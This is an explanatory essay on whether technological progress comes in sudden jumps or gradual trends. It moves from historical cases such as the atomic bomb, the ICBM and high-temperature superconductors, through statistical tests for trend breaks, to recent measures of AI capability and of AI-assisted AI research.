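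The atomic bomb would remain a jump on almost any curve. For about a thousand years, explosives had been between about half and twice as powerful as TNT by weight, and the early atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful. Many of the smaller jumps are much more fragile, which is why the word "robust" matters so much in the study. Grace would not be surprised if further checking changed one or two of the ten events, but would be surprised if it added or removed more than three.

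### Important inventions without a jump

AI Impacts found no robust jump for the printing press, penicillin or the cotton gin, which are among the best-known inventions in history.

Printing appears to have caused a lasting increase in the growth rate of book production. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, the number of books produced in western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, and after Gutenberg's press it doubled every 43. Production in the century when printing arrived was well ahead of the earlier trend, but so was production in several centuries before it, and a lead of a hundred years is not very surprising when there is only one figure per century. The price of books also fell steeply, but it had fallen about as much not long before, apparently because paper replaced parchment.

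*Penicillin and syphilis* (Grace, 2015) examines whether penicillin was a sudden jump in the treatment of syphilis or an excellent discovery that followed a slightly less excellent one. The second description fits better. Doctors already had a drug nicknamed the "magic bullet", and penicillin does not seem to have been much more effective among patients who took their treatment. It was far less unpleasant, though, so more patients were likely to take it. American deaths from syphilis fell a great deal around this time, but the fastest fall began slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. This evidence covers only one disease, and an infection that had no earlier drug would have been a better place to look for a jump.

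Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, which removed the seeds from cotton, comes closest to a jump. AI Impacts estimates that it put the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but the data are too poor to make this estimate robust. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 look like jumps of more than a thousand years each, perhaps only because nobody recorded the machines in between. American cotton production was growing extremely fast before Whitney's gin and continued on the same path after it. Other methods of ginning remained in use for at least sixty years.

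An invention is important if many people use it for things that matter to them. It can become important through a series of small improvements, or by becoming more pleasant or convenient, as penicillin did, without much change in the property the researchers measured. An invention can also make a large jump in a measured property without becoming important. The Paris Gun fired shells about 42 kilometres into the air, far higher than any earlier weapon, but they carried little explosive and could hit nothing smaller than a city. The owners of the ship *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds. Its first American voyage brought in $120,000 instead of the $700,000 they had expected, and in 1864 they sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cables.

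AI Impacts found a similar pattern across the whole collection. It distinguished trends in a product's features, such as the size of a ship, from trends in how well the product does its main job. Counting smaller and uncertain jumps, the 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. None of the six trends in product performance had a large jump. Three further trends were meant to measure value after costs, such as the explosive power a given sum of money buys. These had no jumps at all, though they were also the hardest to measure. One determined engineer can build an enormous ship, but whether it makes a profit also depends on ports, passengers and rival ships.

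The jumps in the study are mostly in measures like height, size and speed, where one example is enough to set a record. Someone predicting when a technology will become useful should therefore expect fewer jumps than the study's 32 percent.

### How the trends were chosen

The 32 percent figure also needs correcting for how AI Impacts found its trends. The group collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering payment for good ones, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. It left out measures that would jump for trivial reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and kept those it could find data for. It did not examine, or did not finish examining, about fifty of the suggestions.

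Choosing cases that seemed likely to contain jumps is a good way to find them, but it tends to overstate how common they are. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound. It may also have missed some jumps, since it followed several trends for only part of their history, but the choice of cases probably has a larger effect.

Sempere later tried to avoid this problem by starting from a Wikipedia list of 50 technologies that was compiled without jumps in mind. He read about each one and judged that 19 had advanced discontinuously, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the 19 big, or 24 percent of the full list. He then assumed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 of the 50, or 8 percent.

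The assumption of a third is a guess. AI Impacts had already examined eight of the areas on Sempere's list and found jumps in three, but eight cases are too few to establish the rate. Because Sempere looked at only 50 technologies, the true share of technologies with big jumps could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 37 percent, even if he judged every one correctly. He also warned that his interest in the subject might lead him to see jumps that weren't there.

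He also used a different standard. He counted radar as a jump because it improved so fast during the Second World War, although the improvement came through several versions, each somewhat better than the last. A graph with a point for every version could show a change in the rate of progress rather than a jump. However, he thought AI Impacts had been too strict in leaving out printing, where the jump may have been real but the data are poor.

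Sempere's estimates imply that a technology has roughly a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, robust jump, the same as AI Impacts' average. This agreement deserves limited weight, because his figure depends on his guess of one third and on counting years from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever came later. Still, both studies suggest that such jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a technology should expect it to go without such a jump for the next few decades.

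### Continuity and novelty

The historian George Basalla went further in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), arguing that every new artefact descends from earlier ones. He traced Whitney's gin, for example, to the charka, an old Indian device that used two rollers to squeeze the seeds out of cotton. If Basalla is right, inventions look isolated mainly because people forget the earlier devices and remember a single heroic inventor. The two obscure gins in AI Impacts' data fit this account well.

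But an invention can build on earlier ones and still be a sudden jump. The *Great Eastern* followed a series of smaller steamships by the same engineer, yet it was several times the size of any other ship afloat. Basalla's argument is about where the ideas for a new machine come from, and we can learn little from it about how much better the machine will be.

In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguished microinventions, small steps that improve an existing technique, from macroinventions, radically new ideas without a clear precedent. He thought that microinventions account for most gains in productivity, but that they would run into diminishing returns without new macroinventions to improve. Because Mokyr defined a macroinvention by the novelty of its idea, it need not be a jump on any measured trend. An early version may even work worse than the technique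 it later replaces.

The hot-air balloon, which the Montgolfier brothers demonstrated in 1783, was a macroinvention of this kind. AI Impacts' altitude data includes a jump of 1,032 years for balloons in 1784, but the jump isn't robust because there were too few earlier records to show a clear trend. This seriously limits the study's use as a test of Dijkstra's claim. A jump is robust only if it departs from an established trend, and the more a technology differs from its predecessors, the less likely it is that anyone was measuring the right thing beforehand.

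Daniel Levinthal, who studies business strategy, explained how gradual technical change can still arrive suddenly. His *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (1998) borrows from biology the idea that a new species can form when part of a population moves to a new habitat. Similarly, a technology may change very little when people first apply it to a new use. But the new users want different things and may have much more money to spend, so the technology develops quickly in a new direction.

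Levinthal's main example is radio. In the 1880s Heinrich Hertz used radio waves in his laboratory to test a theory of electromagnetism. Guglielmo Marconi and others then used them to send telegraph messages, especially to ships, which no cable could reach. Later, engineers learned to transmit speech, and around 1920 companies began broadcasting to the public. Each step built on existing equipment, yet within a few years millions of households had bought a receiver.

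On this account, whether a change is sudden depends partly on the observer. A naval radio operator had seen the equipment improve for two decades before the first broadcasts, while a family that bought its first receiver in the 1920s had probably seen none of that progress. One of Sempere's readers made the same point about European ships, which had improved over centuries, although the Aztecs encountered all those improvements at once.

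## Can a break be recognised before or as it happens?

People can often watch the developments that lead to a jump, though the Aztecs could not have followed the gradual improvement of European ships. Four of AI Impacts' large jumps show what a careful observer could have noticed at the time. Because all four come from a list of jumps, we can't learn from them how often the same signs appear without a jump following.

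### A threshold

In June 1919 two British airmen, John Alcock and Arthur Brown, flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, according to AI Impacts, about four times the speed of the fastest liners.

Planes had improved gradually. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But its longest flight was 852 feet, and a crossing was at least 1,600 miles. Planes got faster for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record because none could fly far enough, so when one finally could, the record reflected all those gains in speed at once.

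The 1,600 miles were a threshold, a level at which gradual improvement in one property suddenly makes a new use possible. Anyone who knew the distance and followed the progress of planes could have expected the jump. Before the First World War, the *Daily Mail* had already offered a large cash prize for the flight.

It was much harder to predict when planes would cross the Atlantic. At the end of 1908 Wilbur Wright flew about 77 miles, nearly 480 times as far as the best flight of 1903. If range had kept growing at that rate, a plane could have crossed the Atlantic by the middle of 1911, eight years before one did.

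Ordinary passengers also had to wait for flights to reach other thresholds, such as comfort and reliability. According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, transatlantic services by propeller plane and flying boat began only in the mid-1930s. The pressurised planes of 1945 still stopped twice and took about 11 hours.

### A faster trend from below

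In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* (2020) estimates its average speed at about 10,000 knots. The previous record for carrying a weapon across the Atlantic was 288 knots, set by a plane in 1945.

Grace argues that people could have predicted this jump, because a ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight. Like a thrown ball, it must start fast enough to reach its target. If we ignore the air and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle travels a distance

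d = 2u² / g

where u is its horizontal speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, it needs a horizontal speed of about 6,900 knots. AI Impacts calculates that the jump would have been smaller than 100 years only if the missile flew slower than 2,314 knots. At that speed, it would have fallen into the sea after about 290 kilometres. Any ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic in 1957 therefore had to be a large jump.

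Rockets were already much faster than planes in 1944, when the German V-2 had a range of about 320 kilometres. By the same formula, its horizontal speed was about 2,400 knots, more than eight times the Atlantic record of the following year. A forecaster could have seen that the record would jump as soon as rockets had enough range, but would have had to follow rockets as well as the ships and planes that had held the record.

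Even experts could miss a break. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket would be impossible for many years, but the R-7 flew less than 12 years later.

### A new mechanism

Before 1945, the signs that a bomb could be thousands of times as powerful as TNT by weight came from nuclear physics, not from the trend in explosives. Physicists had known since the early 1900s that atoms contain enormous amounts of energy, and H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, but nobody then knew how to release the energy quickly.

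On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, addressed the British Association. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cable printed in New Zealand's *Ashburton Guardian*, reported that experiments had proved hopes of releasing atomic energy to be "moonshine". Rutherford had been more careful, dismissing only those who claimed that people could use atomic energy with the methods and knowledge they then had.

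Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently moved to London, was thinking about Rutherford's remark during a walk when he saw how it might become possible. The neutron, a particle discovered the year before, can enter an atom's nucleus easily. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction would keep itself going. If each reaction sets off k others, the number at step n is

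Nₙ = kⁿ

If each reaction sets off two more (k = 2), there are about a thousand reactions after ten steps and a million after twenty, and about 80 steps would use up every atom in a kilogram of uranium. If k is less than 1, the chain dies out. In 1933 nobody knew of an element that could sustain such a chain, and Szilard's experiments with beryllium failed. Rutherford was right about the methods of his time, but Szilard had worked out what discovery would make them out of date.

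Chemists in Berlin made that discovery in December 1938, when they found that neutrons can split uranium. Szilard soon went to Washington to explain its importance to a colleague. In a Web of Stories interview, the colleague recalls that nobody yet knew whether the splitting released extra neutrons. By April 1939, teams in New York and Paris had found that it did. Around 1939, most physicists came to believe that nuclear weapons were plausible, according to *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015).

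From then on, physicists could estimate the size of the jump without looking at any trend in explosives. A kilogram of uranium can release about 80 million megajoules, more than 17 million times the 4.6 megajoules released by a kilogram of TNT. A bomb could therefore waste nearly all of that energy and still be thousands of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists working in Britain, calculated that a 5-kilogram uranium bomb would equal several thousand tons of dynamite.

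Grace also argued that the first nuclear weapons had to be powerful, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. A reader objected that America later built the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon equal to only about 10 tons of TNT. The objection is right about total power, but the Davy Crockett's warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so it was still roughly 400 times as powerful as TNT by weight. Even if the first nuclear weapon had been that small, it would have been a jump in power by weight.

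People who expected the atomic bomb still got important details wrong. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that such bombs might be too heavy for planes. Niels Bohr doubted that any country could separate enough of the rare form of uranium, because the work would take an enormous industrial effort. He was right about the scale of the effort. About 90 percent of the cost of the American bomb project went to building factories and producing the material, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*.

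### A failed theory

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance when it is cold enough. The highest known temperature for superconductivity rose from 4.2 kelvin in 1911 to 23.2 kelvin in 1973. In early 1987 researchers in Alabama and Houston reached 93 kelvin, although most physicists had thought anything much above 30 was impossible.

The supposed limit came from theorists' work on the standard explanation of superconductivity, in which vibrations of the crystal help electrons to form pairs. Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson published the best-known argument for it in 1972. *Vitaly Ginzburg and High Temperature Superconductivity* (2007), a memoir by a former student in a rival Moscow group, gives a modern version of the formula:

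highest temperature = E · e^(−4 − 3/λ)

Here λ is the strength of the attraction between electrons, and E is the energy scale of their repulsion, expressed as a temperature. If E is 58,000 kelvin, the limit is 25 kelvin when λ is 0.8 and about 237 kelvin when λ is 2. The low limit therefore depended on λ being small. Cohen and Anderson thought that a larger λ would make the crystal unstable, but the Moscow group showed that their condition for stability was wrong.

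Sadovskii (2025), in *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors*, writes that critics immediately challenged Cohen and Anderson's argument, yet in 1986 most physicists still believed in a limit of 30 to 40 kelvin. According to *Dielectricity and Hard Phonons*, Cohen and Anderson themselves never claimed that there could be no exceptions.

Experience seemed to support the limit. *Understanding Novel Superconductors with Ab Initio Calculations* (2019) puts the maximum superconducting temperature for the best class of materials then known at about 25 kelvin, close to the 1973 record. Physicists were roughly right about these materials, but they applied the same limit to materials they hadn't tried.

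Earlier signs suggested that other materials might be different. AIP's April 1987 report, *Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen*, describes two oxides, discovered in 1973 and 1975, that superconducted at about 13 kelvin. This was much warmer than experts expected for materials with so few free electrons, though it was not a record. Paul Chu, who led the Houston group, had also found that instability in the crystal did not greatly lower the temperature at which it superconducted. He told Riordon, in *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System*, that this made him think superconductivity above 30 kelvin must be possible.

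In 1986 two researchers at IBM in Zurich reported an oxide that seemed to superconduct at up to 35 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts this as a jump of only 26 years and does not judge it robust. But the result was a strong hint that the supposed limit was wrong. By the end of the year, three other laboratories had reached about 40 kelvin. On 3 February 1987, two weeks before the announcement of superconductivity above 90 kelvin, Anderson said it might be realistic to expect 100. Physicists who took the first oxide seriously had a few months' warning of the much larger jump.

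Surprising results are often mistakes, though. In the 1970s the Soviet physicist Aleksandr Rusakov reported signs of superconductivity at 90 kelvin in copper chloride. Other researchers could not reproduce his results reliably, and the effect became harder to find as the samples improved. *Vitaly Ginzburg and High Temperature Superconductivity* suggests that Rusakov may have seen a real superconductor in traces of an impurity. Chu worried that an error in his own result would end his career, but laboratories around the world confirmed the result within weeks.

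Researchers could not tell from the new record why the limit had failed. Sadovskii thinks electrons in these oxides probably form pairs by another mechanism, which would be a break in kind. But Physics World's *temperatures rising* reports a 2015 finding that hydrogen sulphide under enormous pressure superconducts at 203 kelvin. Sadovskii attributes this to the ordinary mechanism, so the limit was wrong even for the mechanism it was meant to describe.

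### Tests for a break in a trend

Statistical tests can check whether a trend has changed, but they need data from after the change. In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow described a test for a break at a known date. An analyst fits one straight line to all the data, then separate lines to the data before and after the suspected break. If the two lines fit much better than one, the trend has probably changed. The test uses the formula

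F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 4)]

where n is the number of observations and S is the sum of the squared errors around the single line. S₁ and S₂ are the same sums for the two separate lines.

Suppose a machine's performance over eight years is 10.5, 11.5, 13.5, 16.5, 22.5, 27.5, 33.5 and 40.5. These figures follow a trend that rises by 2 units a year until year 4 and by 6 units a year after that, with an error of half a unit added or subtracted each year. The table shows what an analyst who suspects a break after year 4 would find each year. If the trend had not changed, the F statistic would exceed the required value only one time in twenty.

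| Latest data | F | Required F | Enough evidence of a break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 16.2 | 18.5 | No |
| Year 6 | 15.3 | 19.0 | No |
| Year 7 | 32.8 | 9.6 | Yes |
| Year 8 | 41.9 | 6.9 | Yes |

(For year 5, there is only one new figure, so the test uses a variant that compares it with the old line's forecast.)

Progress tripled in year 5, but the test doesn't confirm the change until year 7. It could have done so sooner with a longer or steadier record from before the break, and a jump as large as the atomic bomb's is obvious with little or no testing. Even so, no test of this kind can detect a break before it happens.

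Often nobody knows when the trend changed or how many times. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a method for this problem in 1998. A computer tries every permitted way of dividing the series and keeps the one with the smallest total squared error. The analyst then tests whether each additional break improves the fit by more than chance would. These tests must be stricter than Chow's, because searching many dates is more likely to turn up an apparent break by chance.

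In the example, the figure for year 4 fits both lines well, so the method would date the break a year too early. Dividing the series after year 3 gives total squared errors of about 1.3, compared with 2.0 for the correct division after year 4. The method also requires a minimum number of observations on each side of a break, often 15 percent of the series. With that setting and 100 years of annual data, an analyst could not date a break to the most recent 14 years.

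Even a clear result shows only that the trend changed. In the example, comparing the slopes shows that the rate changed without a large jump. The figures contain nothing about the cause, so we can't use them to tell whether rules learned from the older machine still hold.

### How the measure can mislead

A technology may jump on one measure but not on another. The atomic bomb was an enormous advance in explosive power by weight, but AI Impacts found no clear advance in power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, while an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for the same explosive power, or $111,000 if one includes a share of the whole project. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT leaves out the cost of turning it into bombs. The right measure depends on whether someone is planning how many bombers to send or how much to spend.

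The scale of a graph also affects how large a break looks. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so a trend that doubles every year becomes a straight line. The 1987 step from 35 to 93 kelvin is about three times as tall as all the progress from 1911 to 1973 on an ordinary scale, but only a little over half as tall on a logarithmic one. AI Impacts assumed that the record had been rising by a fixed amount each year, which makes the step equal to 140 years of progress. Assuming a fixed percentage instead reduces it to about 34 years.

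A pass mark can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a class's average score rises by 5 points a year from 50 to 70, and the pass mark is 60. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the share of pupils who pass will be 2, 16, 50, 84 and then 98 percent, rising fastest in the middle. A pass mark can also hide a jump. If the average then leapt to 90, the pass rate could rise by at most 2 points. The Atlantic speed record worked like a pass mark, because a plane's speed didn't count until it could fly the whole way.

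Forecasters also have trouble telling lasting exponential growth from the start of an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a limit. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate is

r · (1 − y / L)

where y is the current level, L is the limit and r is the initial growth rate. While y is only 5 percent of L, growth is still 95 percent as fast as r. Compare three trends that start at 1 and at first almost double each year, one with a limit of 100, one with a limit of 1,000 and one with no limit. After three years they stand at 7.5, 7.9 and 8.0, which would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. After ten years they stand at 91, 506 and 1,024.

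The 2012 blog post *superconductors picture of progress* notes that an exponential curve seems to fit the early superconductor record but would predict superconductors that work in a hot oven. An S-curve fits better, but it suggests that progress is close to a limit, and the author wasn't sure of that. Three years later, hydrogen sulphide beat the previous high-pressure record by 39 kelvin. An S-curve may describe one class of materials well and still fail when researchers discover another.

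### Questions to ask

The questions below help distinguish a jump, a change of rate and a break in kind. More than one answer can be "yes", since a new technology may combine all three.

| Question | What "yes" suggests | When can people answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a new use require a minimum level of some property that is improving steadily? | A jump when the technology reaches that level | In advance, though the date is hard to predict |
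| Is a rival method improving faster than the current record-holder? | A jump or a change of rate when it overtakes | In advance, if someone is measuring the rival |
| Does a newly discovered mechanism have a much higher physical limit? | A possible jump | After the discovery but often before anyone builds a device |
| Have several laboratories confirmed a result that accepted theory excludes? | A possible break in kind, or simply a mistaken theory | As it happens |
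| Is the latest figure far ahead on every reasonable curve and measure? | A jump | As soon as the figure is available |
| Do later figures continue along a steeper or flatter line? | A change of rate | Only afterwards |
| Has the reason behind a familiar rule disappeared, or does something now outweigh it? | A break in kind for that rule | Often in advance, but only for rules that someone thinks to check |

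## Is AI progress gradual or abrupt?

Whether AI seems to advance gradually or abruptly depends largely on the measure. Between March and September 2026, the best score on one well-known test rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent. In the eight months to July, the share of American firms using AI rose only from about 18 to 22 percent. Broader measures of ability fall in between, and the scoring of some can make steady progress look sudden.

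### A trend that became steeper

No single test can track AI for long, because early models fail almost every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining nearly 40 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. It uses a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. In a simple version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

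P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model two units below the question's difficulty has a 12 percent chance, a model level with it has a 50 percent chance, and a model two units above it has an 88 percent chance.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though the estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch rated GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, which is about 16 points a year. The best public models have therefore kept close to the faster rate for more than two years, so the rate of progress has changed.

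There may have been a jump as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later models. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all earlier kinds. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the earlier kinds. But several curves that bend steadily upward predicted almost as well, so the data can't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

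The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of programming problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The ECI is good evidence of how fast models improve at tasks testers can score, but not of how useful each extra point is.

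### Longer and longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI can do. It pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

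METR fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50 percent horizon, the curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 16 hours and β = 1, a model completes half of all 16-hour tasks, 80 percent of four-hour tasks and 94 percent of one-hour tasks. This is roughly the position of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in early 2026. METR put its 50 percent horizon at 16 hours or more, and its 80 percent horizon was about four hours, according to the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. GPT-4, released three years earlier, had a 50 percent horizon of about three and a half minutes.

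How fast the horizon doubles depends heavily on the start date chosen for the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, estimated a doubling time of about seven months. METR (2026) recalculated the trend with more tasks, and the UK government's AI Security Institute made its own estimate for the 80 percent horizon.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
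|---|---|---|
| Original paper, since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR in January 2026, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR in January 2026, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR in January 2026, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| UK AI Security Institute, 80 percent horizon | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

METR later corrected an error that had overstated recent time horizons by up to 20 percent, so the 89-day doubling time may be slightly too short. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a milder acceleration of 40 percent in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

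METR's estimates of how quickly AI time horizons double are more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would not change the doubling time, because it would scale every horizon by the same factor.

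Equal steps on METR's graph may not be equally hard, though. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models could pass through the easy stretch quickly without improving much, so a burst of progress on the graph may be partly an artifact of the scale.

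METR warns that its current tasks can't give reliable values above 16 hours. The best models reached that level in the spring of 2026, so the graph can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

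The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since they come with full instructions and a computer can score them. METR found that AI did substantially worse when people judged its work as a whole. A 16-hour task is one that would take a skilled person new to the project 16 hours, and someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

### Sudden scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small computer games that come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best AI score was 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September.

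These figures look like a jump, but AI Impacts' method can't measure the jump in years because there was no earlier trend to compare them with. The designers had also looked for games that were easy for people but hard for AI at the time, so the first scores were bound to be low.

The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the fairest for comparing models. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the information a model keeps in view. Anyone who compared 99.9 percent with the March score would mistake some of the software's effect for progress in the model.

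*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, listed abilities that small language models lacked and large ones had. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 failed almost all sums with two- and three-digit numbers, but a version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training) did much better. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the small models.

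Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the leap. Suppose an answer has L symbols and counts as correct only if the model gets every one right. If the model has a chance p of getting each symbol right, then

share of correct answers = p^L

When an answer has ten symbols and all must be right, raising a model's accuracy on each symbol from 50 to 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent raises the share of correct answers from 0.1 to 0.6, 2.8, 10.7 and 34.9 percent. Accuracy per symbol improves by the same amount each time, but the share of correct answers stays near zero and then rises steeply. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's sums by how close each answer was to the right one, the improvement was smooth rather than sudden. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent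 abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two ways of scoring, neither of which gave credit for near misses.

This showed that a model's score can jump without an abrupt change in the model itself. The jump can still matter, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Getting every digit right is a threshold, like being able to fly the whole way across the Atlantic.

More recent work suggests that chance also affects whether progress looks abrupt. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), by Rosie Zhao and colleagues, describes training small models that differed only in their random starting points. On some tasks, the models split into a group that learned the skill and a group that didn't. The probability that a model learns the skill can rise gradually with size, but a researcher who trains only one model of each size may see a sudden jump.

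We can partly correct for the scoring on ARC-AGI-3 by using log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), which in Epoch's formula rise at a steady rate if ability does. On this scale, the best result rose from −5.3 in March to −0.8 in late July, or about 1.1 units a month, and then to 0.5 in early September, or about 1.0 a month. Progress was extremely fast but fairly even, though this is based on only three results, and the ARC-AGI-3 score is not simply the share of correct answers.

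### Use by firms

The Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from about 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). These figures measure adoption rather than capability, and David's history of the dynamo gives good reason to expect adoption to lag well behind capability.

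An earlier version of the question, which asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, gave roughly 10 percent. A graph that joined the two versions would show a jump caused by the change in wording. The survey also doesn't measure how much a firm uses AI. A shop whose owner sometimes asks a chatbot to draft a letter counts the same as a company that runs thousands of AI agents.

AI use can grow much faster among people who already have the tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, 62 percent more than in September.

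### AI that helps to build AI

If AI does more of the research that improves AI, the pace of progress will depend less on how many researchers a company employs and more on how good its models already are. That could be a fundamental change even if measured progress showed no sudden jump. People call the extreme case, in which AI builds its own successors, recursive self-improvement. Some of this feedback is old, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so what matters most is how strong it has become.

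Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. Work counts as led by Claude only once Claude's role in it passes a threshold, so gradual growth in that role could appear as a sudden rise in the percentage.

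Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

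METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic's pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times its earlier pace.

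Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, but they could be accurate without contradicting its own estimate. If AI speeds up a share s of the work 12 times and leaves the rest unchanged, then

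overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / 12)

which is about 2 when s is 55 percent. Even if AI did that share of the work instantly, the whole would go only 2.2 times as fast, because people would still need the same time for the rest.

### How good is the evidence for a speed-up?

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which counts slightly in the estimate's favour.

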